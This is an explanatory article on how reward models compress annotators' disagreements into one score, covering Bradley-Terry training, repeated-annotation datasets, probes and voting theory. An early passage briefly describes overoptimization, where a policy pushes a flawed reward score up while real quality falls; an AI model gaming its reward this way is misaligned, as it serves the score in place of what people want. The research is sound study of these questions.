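# Annotator disagreement in the hidden states of reward models

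## How a reward model turns many judgments into one score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score, that predicts how much people will like the response. Companies that build chatbots use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The annotators who make these choices, usually paid contractors, sometimes disagree, and a single score can't show this disagreement. A joke that half of them love and the other half find offensive can get the same score as a joke that everybody finds mildly amusing.

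In its last step, a reward model reduces its hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, to a single score. Researchers have asked whether the hidden state retains some trace of the disagreement among annotators that the score leaves out, and whether developers could use that trace to identify scores that deserve less trust.

### The training pipeline

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that helped turn raw language models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

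The standard early example is InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. The reward model was trained on the pairwise comparisons in these rankings, with 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine responses. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time.

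In the last step the language model, now known as the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually hold the policy back a little. In their work on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, rewarded the policy with

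R = score − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term makes it costly for the policy to favor responses that the starting model would rarely have produced. One reason for it is that the reward model has seen only responses of a certain kind, and its scores for very different ones may be worthless. If developers optimize too hard against a flawed score, real quality stops rising or falls while the score keeps climbing, which is known as overoptimization.

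Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without the computation needed to train the policy further. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. As in reinforcement learning, the rest of the system receives only the score from the reward model, so if the divisive joke scores 1.3 and the inoffensive one 1.2, the user sees the divisive joke.

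RLHF no longer dominates the training of assistants as it did in 2023. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on rewards that a program can verify. According to Lambert, preference training is now largely for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people will probably disagree about these.

### From hidden state to score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already exists, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer with a single output, the reward head. The prompt and response pass through the network together. At every layer the network computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the vector for the last token at the last layer normally serves as the hidden state. With x for the prompt and y for the response, the score is

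r(x, y) = w · h(x, y),

where h is the hidden state and w, the reward head, is a vector of the same length. The dot means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. (Some implementations also add a constant.)

The reward model reduces a hidden state with thousands of entries to a single number. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the hidden state has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version and 12,288 in GPT-3. Very different hidden states can therefore receive the same score. In a simplified case with three entries, if w is (1, 1, 0), the hidden states (2, 1, 5) and (1, 2, −5) both score 3. In a model with 4,096 entries, the hidden state can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Whether any of these directions relates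 to how people disagree about a response is an empirical question.

This design is still in use. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training large reasoning models, is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear predictor on its last hidden layer. *OR Else* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the underlying language model frozen and trains only a small neural network on top of the hidden state. The output is still a single score, but it is no longer a plain weighted sum.

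### The Bradley-Terry model

Annotators supply choices, and a reward model has to output scores. The bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r_A − r_B, called the margin, is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that a person prefers A, 0.85 means 70%, 2.2 means 90%, and 4.6 means 99%.

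Training then consists in making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

When both responses have the same score, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's, and grows without limit as it falls further below. Training normally updates both the reward head and the language model beneath it, so the hidden state also comes to reflect the preferences in the data.

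The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Because a score has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses, a middling score doesn't show that people disagree about the response.

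As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula also assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so it makes no difference who supplied a label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes annotators under this assumption as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system". A vote against the majority then counts as an error.

### Ten annotators, one pair

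Information about disagreement can be lost at two points in this process. The first is before training, when developers decide how to handle conflicting labels from people who judged the same pair. According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the standard choice is to keep only the majority label. The alternative is to use each annotator's label as a separate training example.

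Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, and seven prefer A. Majority pooling records only "A wins", the same entry a 10–0 vote would produce. The loss for this entry is 0.69 when the margin (A's score minus B's) is 0, 0.36 when it is 0.85, and 0.05 when it is 3. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the label sets no target for how large the margin should be. In practice the margin stays finite because developers stop training early, usually after one pass through the data, and because the same weights must also fit thousands of other pairs.

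If all ten labels go in, the total loss at margin m is

−7 log σ(m) − 3 log σ(−m).

Now a large margin incurs a high loss on the three dissenting labels. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives 7(1 − σ(m)) = 3σ(m), so σ(m) = 0.7 and m = log(7/3), about 0.85. The average loss per label is 0.61 at that margin and 0.95 at a margin of 3. In general, training with this loss adjusts the predicted probabilities until they match the win rates among the human labels, which is the intuition *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives in its brief treatment of RLHF.

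A real reward model is trained on many pairs, some of which may be so alike that the model cannot tell them apart. If 70% of the population prefers A in each of a large number of such pairs, training on individual labels still leads to a margin of 0.85. If instead ten people vote on each pair and only the majority's choice is kept as the label, A wins on about 85% of the pairs, B wins on about 5%, and the rest are ties. Without the ties, A has 95% of the labels even though only 70% of people prefer it, and the margin rises to about 2.9.

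Often a comparison has only one label, so there is nothing to pool. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons, to save money. A single label is like one draw from the votes a larger group would have cast. If 70% of annotators would prefer the first response in each of many similar pairs, about 70% of the single labels will still favor it, but no one can tell from one label whether annotators would have disagreed about that particular pair.

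In theory, keeping individual labels and pooling them each have advantages. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyzed a simplified model of labeling. They found that individual labels make it easier to train a well-calibrated model, one whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, while methods using pooled labels learn more slowly but are more robust. Methods that use all the labels have the advantage when they match, or can learn, how people actually produce labels. One likely mismatch is the assumption that everyone shares one preference mechanism.

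Information is lost a second time when the hidden state is reduced to a score, even if every label is kept. Suppose the margin is 0.85 and the votes could have come from either of two groups of ten people. In the first, three people like short answers and always choose B because it is shorter. In the second, all ten find A very slightly better but pay little attention, and each chooses B three times in ten. Either group can produce a 7–3 vote, which gives the same training target, and neither the majority label nor the margin shows which group the vote came from. Asking again a week later could tell them apart, because the same three people in the first group would choose B, while in the second it would probably be a different few.

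### Terms for disagreement and uncertainty

The first group shows persistent disagreement. Its members differ in stable ways, so they still disagree when they answer again. The second shows label noise, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question caused by inattention, error or indifference. Real labels contain both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that preference labels reflect. Fatigue belongs with noise, and values belong with persistent disagreement. Ambiguity could belong with either, since two people may each stick to their own reading of a vague prompt.

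Statisticians instead distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the labels themselves, which more data of the same kind would not remove. If 70% of a population prefers A, a thousand votes will still split roughly 700 to 300. Both of the imagined groups have this kind of uncertainty, so measuring it does not separate persistent disagreement from label noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having too little relevant data. A reward model that has seen only everyday conversation may score a topology proof unreliably even if every topologist would judge the proof alike. Ten votes also leave some epistemic uncertainty, since a 7–3 result is compatible with a true share for A between about 35% and 93% (a 95% confidence interval).

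Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of several reward models or reward heads fitted to the same task. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such methods, describes a version that uses the average of the heads' outputs as the score and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The uncertainty is low if five heads output 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and high if their outputs range from −2 to 3. The word "disagreement" is commonly used for both ensembles and people, which can cause confusion because five heads can all give the same margin of 0.85 for a pair of responses that sharply divides people.

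Researchers find out what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a small classifier or regression, on hidden states while the reward model stays frozen. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes for six properties of responses, including harmlessness and verbosity. In the simplest harmlessness test, the probe had to label a response harmful or harmless from its hidden state. A probe for disagreement would label a pair of responses contested or uncontested.

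The common measure for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random contested pair above a random uncontested one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.7 does this 70% of the time, guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. A detector can also work without a probe, by rating pairs higher the closer their margin is to zero. A probe has to beat this simple rule to show that the hidden state holds more information about disagreement than the score does.

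Experiments can address three questions. Does a reward model's hidden state contain information about disagreement that the score lacks? Can a probe or a different kind of reward head extract this information and distinguish persistent disagreement from label noise and from the model's lack of data? If so, does the information help during optimization, when the policy produces responses that no annotator has seen?

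## What repeated annotations show about disagreement and the score

Most public preference datasets don't show which pairs annotators disagreed on, because their creators either collected one label per comparison or published only the pooled label. With help from the original creators, Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They then studied why annotators had disagreed and how ordinary reward models score the pairs that divided them.

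### Two datasets with the votes left in

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, and four people compared each pair. Two were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as having a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Annotators either called a tie or chose the better response and marked it as significantly or slightly better.

HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing responses directly. Zhang and colleagues then turned the ratings into preferences, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

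In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a pair counts as contested if the annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are contested. The standard release of HelpSteer2 lacks many of these pairs because it leaves out examples with high disagreement.

The researchers also computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. They weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so "A is significantly better" against "B is significantly better" counts far more than "A is slightly better" against "A is significantly better". Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low.

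The share of contested pairs depends heavily on how "contested" is defined. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, counted every MultiPref pair with votes on both sides, however slight the preferences, and got 46%. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting cases where only one called a tie. The share also depends on the number of annotators, since a fifth vote can turn an agreed pair into a contested one but not the reverse.

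### Why the annotators disagreed

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their labels agreed moderately well (a kappa of just under 0.6). The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
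|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying vs. refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal vs. another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity comes first in both columns. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses the considerations in 356 words, while the other uses 53 to say that it depends on the recipient. An underspecified prompt in HelpSteer2 reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response introduces itself as a robust and scalable database, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are fair readings of the request. The choice between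 two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" is a matter of aesthetic taste.

Disputes about refusals are common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve things like verbosity, complexity or the reading of a vague prompt, and that most come from "individual predilections" rather than annotator errors. However, researchers inferred these causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators. If one response is seven times as long as the other, length could well have divided people, but one would also expect careless, random votes when two responses differ in length but hardly at all in quality. The list of causes therefore describes the contested pairs without showing that the same person would take the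 same side again.

In an older study, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) re-examined the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. In one pair, 22 people split 11–11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip. In another, all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor explain most of the difference by the size of the gap in quality, without appealing to taste. In their account, people split when two responses are about equally good.

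Jha's figures for MultiPref do not obviously fit this. Jha grouped the pairs by the gap in overall quality between the two language models that wrote the answers. Experts and crowdworkers reached different majority verdicts about half the time in every group, from 48% for closely matched models to 51% for widely separated ones. But this is only a rough test, because the quality of a single answer can differ from the model's overall quality.

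### What the score does with contested pairs

If a reward model's score reflected disagreement, contested pairs should have small margins. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on either majority labels or all individual labels. They evaluated the models on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average probability that the models assigned to the higher-scored response, which is always at least 0.5. In a "strongly contested" pair, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

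| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, individual labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly contested | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

In MultiPref, the models favored one response about as strongly in contested pairs as in agreed ones. With majority labels, the probabilities for both kinds of pair correspond to margins of about 1.3 to 1.4. HelpSteer2 shows a small difference in the expected direction. Its averages for contested pairs fall between those for agreed winners and agreed ties, slightly nearer to the agreed winners.

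The columns for individual labels are more surprising. A 2–2 vote pulls the margin towards zero, so training on every vote should lower a model's confidence on contested pairs. On MultiPref, however, the probability fell almost as much for agreed winners (0.12) as for contested pairs (about 0.13). Individual labels can lower the margin specifically for new contested pairs only if the model detects from the text that people will disagree and reflects this in the two scores, which these models did not do.

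Zhang and colleagues also tested the rule that a small margin indicates a contested pair. With the six models they trained, the rule's AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing. It did no better with two large public reward models, with an AUROC of 0.494 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and 0.400 for Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the rule ranks pairs in the wrong order more often than in the right one. With Nemotron, a randomly chosen contested pair has a larger margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair 60% of the time. Reversing the rule would give an AUROC of 0.60, but it would be rash to rely on this. If the test used the strongly contested pairs and the pairs with an agreed winner (74 and 127 in MultiPref, 69 and 298 in HelpSteer2), chance could move the result by about 0.04 in either direction. In that case, the values between 0.44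 and 0.49 are compatible with guessing, and only Nemotron's is clearly below 0.5.

The AUROC also depends on which pairs the detector had to tell apart. The positives were pairs with "significantly diverging preferences". The definition of the measure describes the negatives only as "high-agreement preferences", which may or may not include agreed ties. Ties have the smallest margins in the table, so the rule would wrongly flag many of them, and including them would lower the AUROC even if the model treated agreed winners and contested pairs alike. Comparing another detector with these numbers would require testing it on the same negatives.

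Language models prompted to judge which of two responses is better behave much like the reward models. In Zhang and colleagues' test on MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used far more annotators per item. Twenty-five people rated each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The study also collected 12,500 judgments comparing pairs of responses, again with 25 people per pair. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less with the average human rating on the responses that people disagreed about most. Some of this drop is probably statistical, because responses with many high and many low ratings have averages near the middle of the scale, and correlations tend to shrink when the averages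 are close together. Even so, developers would have good reason to trust the score less on such responses, and the Zhang experiments suggest that they could not identify these responses from the margin.

All of these results concern outputs, so they cannot show whether the hidden state lacks information about disagreement or the reward head does not use it. Zhang and colleagues detected disagreement better with models they trained to predict a spread of rewards, so at least some disagreement is predictable from the text. But that training also changed the hidden states, so the result does not show what an ordinary reward model retains. In practice, the margin is a weak baseline for a probe of an ordinary model to beat, at least on these two datasets.

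### The shape of the disagreement

Ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4 show disagreement, as do ratings of 0, 0, 4 and 4, but only the second set looks like a split into two groups. Wang and colleagues measured how often each kind of disagreement occurs, to motivate a reward model that can predict a rating distribution with several peaks. They put the HelpSteer2 ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 and looked at single responses instead of pairs. For helpfulness, 43% of responses have ratings that span two points or more, 28% have ratings in clusters separated by a gap, and 24% have both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness are almost the same (42%, 28% and 24%), although one might expect more agreement there.

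The first of these numbers is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. Suppose everybody has the same opinion of a response and ratings vary only by chance, with each person giving a 3 half of the time and a 2 or a 4 a quarter of the time each. Four such ratings will span two points in 43% of cases, but only about 5% of the time will they include both 2s and 4s with no 3s. The 28% with separate clusters is therefore much harder to explain as small random variation around a shared opinion.

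Larger errors could still explain some of the clustering. One careless 0 alongside three 4s counts as a cluster, and if one rating in ten were careless, about a third of responses with four ratings would contain at least one careless rating. Three to five ratings per response are too few to tell whether a lone outlying rating is a mistake or a minority opinion.

In MultiPref, 37% of pairs have separated votes on overall preference, but 87% have completely consistent votes on which response is less harmful. Careless annotators would presumably judge harm carelessly too, so this is evidence against carelessness as the main cause of disagreement. But harm is easy to judge when neither response is harmful, so even careless annotators might agree on those pairs.

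### Would the same person answer the same way again?

The most direct evidence on whether annotators repeat their own judgments comes from a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called a response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. In the InstructGPT data, two different contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The tasks differ, and ten people is a very small sample, but people may disagree with their own earlier answers about as often as they disagree with each other.

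Noise of this size would be enough to produce figures like those from MultiPref. Ignoring ties, an annotator who picks their favorite of two responses 80% of the time will repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Four such annotators with the same favorite will be unanimous on only 41% of pairs, so 59% would be contested even though the annotators have no lasting differences. The share in MultiPref is lower, partly because Zhang and colleagues filtered out pairs with only slight preferences. A high rate of contested pairs is therefore weak evidence of persistent disagreement.

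The same arithmetic applies to apparent disagreement between groups. On 2,885 MultiPref pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Jha found that the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Four people with the same favorite and the same 80% reliability would produce such reversals in 11% of the pairs where both groups are unanimous. Showing that the groups differ would require comparing the 9.2% with the rate for mixed teams of one expert and one crowdworker. Jha's experiment with language models as judges is better evidence of a real difference. All three judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, which would be odd if the two groups were interchangeable. The experts may hold different opinions or just be less consistent.

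Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether annotations reflect preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answers. Some people have no opinion and answer to be cooperative. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Some answers result from the task itself, for example because the annotator misread it. The rest are genuine preferences.

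In two datasets, some annotators rated the same or very similar text more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

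The researchers classified 44 cases from PRISM in which identical text received ratings that differed by 15 points or more. They judged that 25 reflected no opinion and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. They attributed only one to a genuine but unsettled preference.

These numbers describe answers that were already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most annotations are meaningless. In PRISM, four out of five repeated ratings stayed within 15 points. Ratings also shift more easily than choices. An annotator who is stricter on Tuesday than on Monday may rate both responses 20 points lower and still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably rest on stable preferences. They worry about questions of values, where developers most want to know what people think.

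Inconsistent annotators' errors do not cancel out over many annotators, as random errors would, because these annotators pull the average in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale itself, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but the errors would still not cancel.

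Their argument also complicates the idea of persistent disagreement. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their reading consistently for years, so each would give the same answers on a repeat test. Yet they may want the same things from a chatbot and differ only about a word in the instructions, which the developers could clarify.

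Evidence outside MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also gives some support for treating disagreement as signal. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses to a prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, so picking one winner would discard a defensible answer.

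This is a good argument against forcing a choice, but it is not evidence that annotators fall into groups with stable, differing preferences. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If everyone had accepted each response with that probability regardless of its content, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. A person who finds two answers equally acceptable is close to indifferent between them, so forcing a choice would mostly add label noise.

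Training results suggest that contested pairs are useful. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained only on the pairs with the lowest agreement did worst, as expected if many of those labels were close to random. But the most accurate model was trained on a mixture of high- and low-agreement pairs, and it beat the model trained only on the clearest cases. Contested pairs may help because they are hard and expose the model to small differences in quality that easy pairs lack. In that case, they would be informative about quality but not necessarily about who prefers what.

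Discussion can also reduce disagreement. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers in the Stiennon project agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons between summaries when they worked alone, depending on the difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Some may have given in to a colleague, but people with firmly different tastes would not normally converge so far, so many had probably overlooked something. Summaries contain facts that can be checked, though, and discussion would probably do less to settle a question of taste, such as whether a recipe in nonsense verse is charming.

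The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Zhang and colleagues make. Contested pairs have recognizable features, such as a large difference in length or two readings of the prompt, and small random errors do not easily explain the clusters in the ratings. But developers rarely ask the same person to rate a pair twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement would persist if they did. A probe trained to recognize contested pairs in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 would learn from labels that mix persistent disagreement with label noise in unknown proportions, and a high AUROC would not show which of the two it had detected.

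## What preference labels can and cannot reveal about disagreement

Collecting more votes of the same kind would not show what such a probe had detected, because very different groups of people can produce the same votes. Researchers cannot check a probe against information its labels do not contain. How much information the labels contain is partly a mathematical question, and recent theory answers much of it.

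### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the task. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which task a label came from. Hidden context also includes momentary lapses of attention, so it covers both persistent disagreement and label noise.

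Their main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students who give feedback have high incomes and find this information slightly annoying, so they each lose 1 point of utility, while the other 20% each gain 10 points. Including the information raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per student. But 80% of the votes go against it, so Bradley-Terry training gives the answer without it a score about 1.4 higher.

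The votes don't show how much anyone cares. If the low-income students gained only 3 points, the average would be −0.2 instead of 1.2, but every vote would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that uses only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, can always recover the ranking by average utility.

With two responses, the score simply follows the majority. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it ranks them by Borda count, after a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a person prefers it to another response:

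BC(a) = average, over all other responses b, of P(a preferred to b).

Suppose ten people compare three answers to the same question: a detailed one, a short one and a table. Six like the detailed answer best and the table least. The other four like the short answer best and the detailed one least.

| | Detailed answer | Short answer | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for six people | 10 | 4 | 0 |
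| Utility for four people | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The detailed answer has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by six votes to four. The short answer still has the highest Borda count, because all ten people prefer it to the table. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives the short answer a score 0.31 higher than the detailed answer's and 1.55 higher than the table's. The reward model then predicts that 42% of people prefer the detailed answer to the short one, but 60% do.

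This happens because the best fit only has to match each response's average win rate. The fitted scores predict that the short answer wins 58% of the time against the detailed one and 82% against the table. The true figures are 40% and 100%, which have the same average, 70%. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The predicted probabilities match the votes on every pair only if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the pooled choices. Without the table in the data, the detailed answer would score higher than the short one, so a margin can also depend on which other responses annotators compared.

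The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give every response any score. Real datasets often have only two responses per prompt, and the network uses the same weights for all responses, so the Borda count is an idealization. The two rankings also agree if the hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every response. Ordinary carelessness may therefore do little harm to the ranking. The harm comes from contexts that affect some responses much more than others.

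Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with items numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an item's utility for everyone equals its number. From 0.8 up, half the people value an item at twice its number and the rest value it at 0, so its average utility still equals its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at item 0.8. An item that half the people value at 1.6 and the other half at 0 therefore scores about the same as an item everybody values at 0.35, much like the divisive joke and the mildly amusing one.

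Borda counts also give people a reason to vote insincerely. If the six fans of the detailed answer claimed to prefer the table to the short answer, the short answer's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and their favorite would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users with a stake in the result might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response. But these models still learn from ordinary comparisons, and the variance reflects every kind of hidden context, including annotators' lapses of attention.

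### Three quantities behind a vote

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what different kinds of labels establish about the people who supply them. They code a preference for response A as +1 and a preference for B as −1. Any other answer, such as a tie, an abstention, a refusal or a judgment that the two are incomparable, is coded as 0. A person's m is the mean of the answers they would give if they judged the same pair many times. Someone who always prefers A has an m of 1, and someone who picks A 70% of the time and B otherwise has an m of 0.4.

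Three quantities then describe a population's view of one pair:

- μ, the average preference, is the mean of m across people.
- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across people.
- α, the non-binary mass, is the average probability that a person's answer is 0.

Most preference data consist of anonymous forced choices. Annotators have to pick A or B, and nothing in the data links two answers to the same person. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference then choose as if by tossing a fair coin. The share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2, so a 70–30 vote means μ = 0.4. The votes depend on nothing else about the population. Each of the following populations produces a 70–30 vote:

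| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A seven times in ten | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone prefers A four times in ten and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.6 | 42% | 42% | 60% |

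The first two rows are the groups from the first section, the one with three lovers of short answers and the one whose members all pay little attention. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices fix μ exactly, given enough of them, but leave τ and α free to take any values with

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

These limits exist because a person who often has no preference cannot also lean strongly to one side. The researchers showed how to construct a population for every combination of values within these limits. For a 70–30 vote, α can be anything up to 0.6 and τ anything up to 0.84 − α. In a 50–50 vote, everyone may be equally likely to choose either response, half the people may firmly want one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference.

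If two populations have the same μ, no statistical test can use forced choices to tell them apart better than chance. Any such test has two error rates, one for each population, and they add up to 100%. At least one of them is therefore 50% or more, however many votes the test uses.

Lopsided votes are more informative than even splits, which are compatible with any amount of persistent disagreement. A true 95–5 split means μ = 0.9, so τ is at most 0.19 and α at most 0.1. Near-unanimous votes from a large group can therefore rule out a large amount of persistent disagreement.

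### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Asking the same people again reveals τ. Two answers coded as +1 or −1 differ with probability (1 − E)/2, where E is the average of their product. For two different people, E is μ². For two answers from one person it is m², and the average of m² across people is μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. So

two people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and

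one person changes their answer with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person asked twice changes their answer, is τ/2. In the 70–30 case, two people disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), whatever the cause. If the split comes entirely from persistent differences between people, nobody changes their answer, so the gap is 0.42 and τ is 0.84. If it comes entirely from noise, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, so the gap and τ are both zero.

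The same calculation works for averages over a dataset, but both rates have to come from the same pairs. For example, combining the 32% of changed answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* with the 27% disagreement between InstructGPT contractors gives τ = −0.10, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

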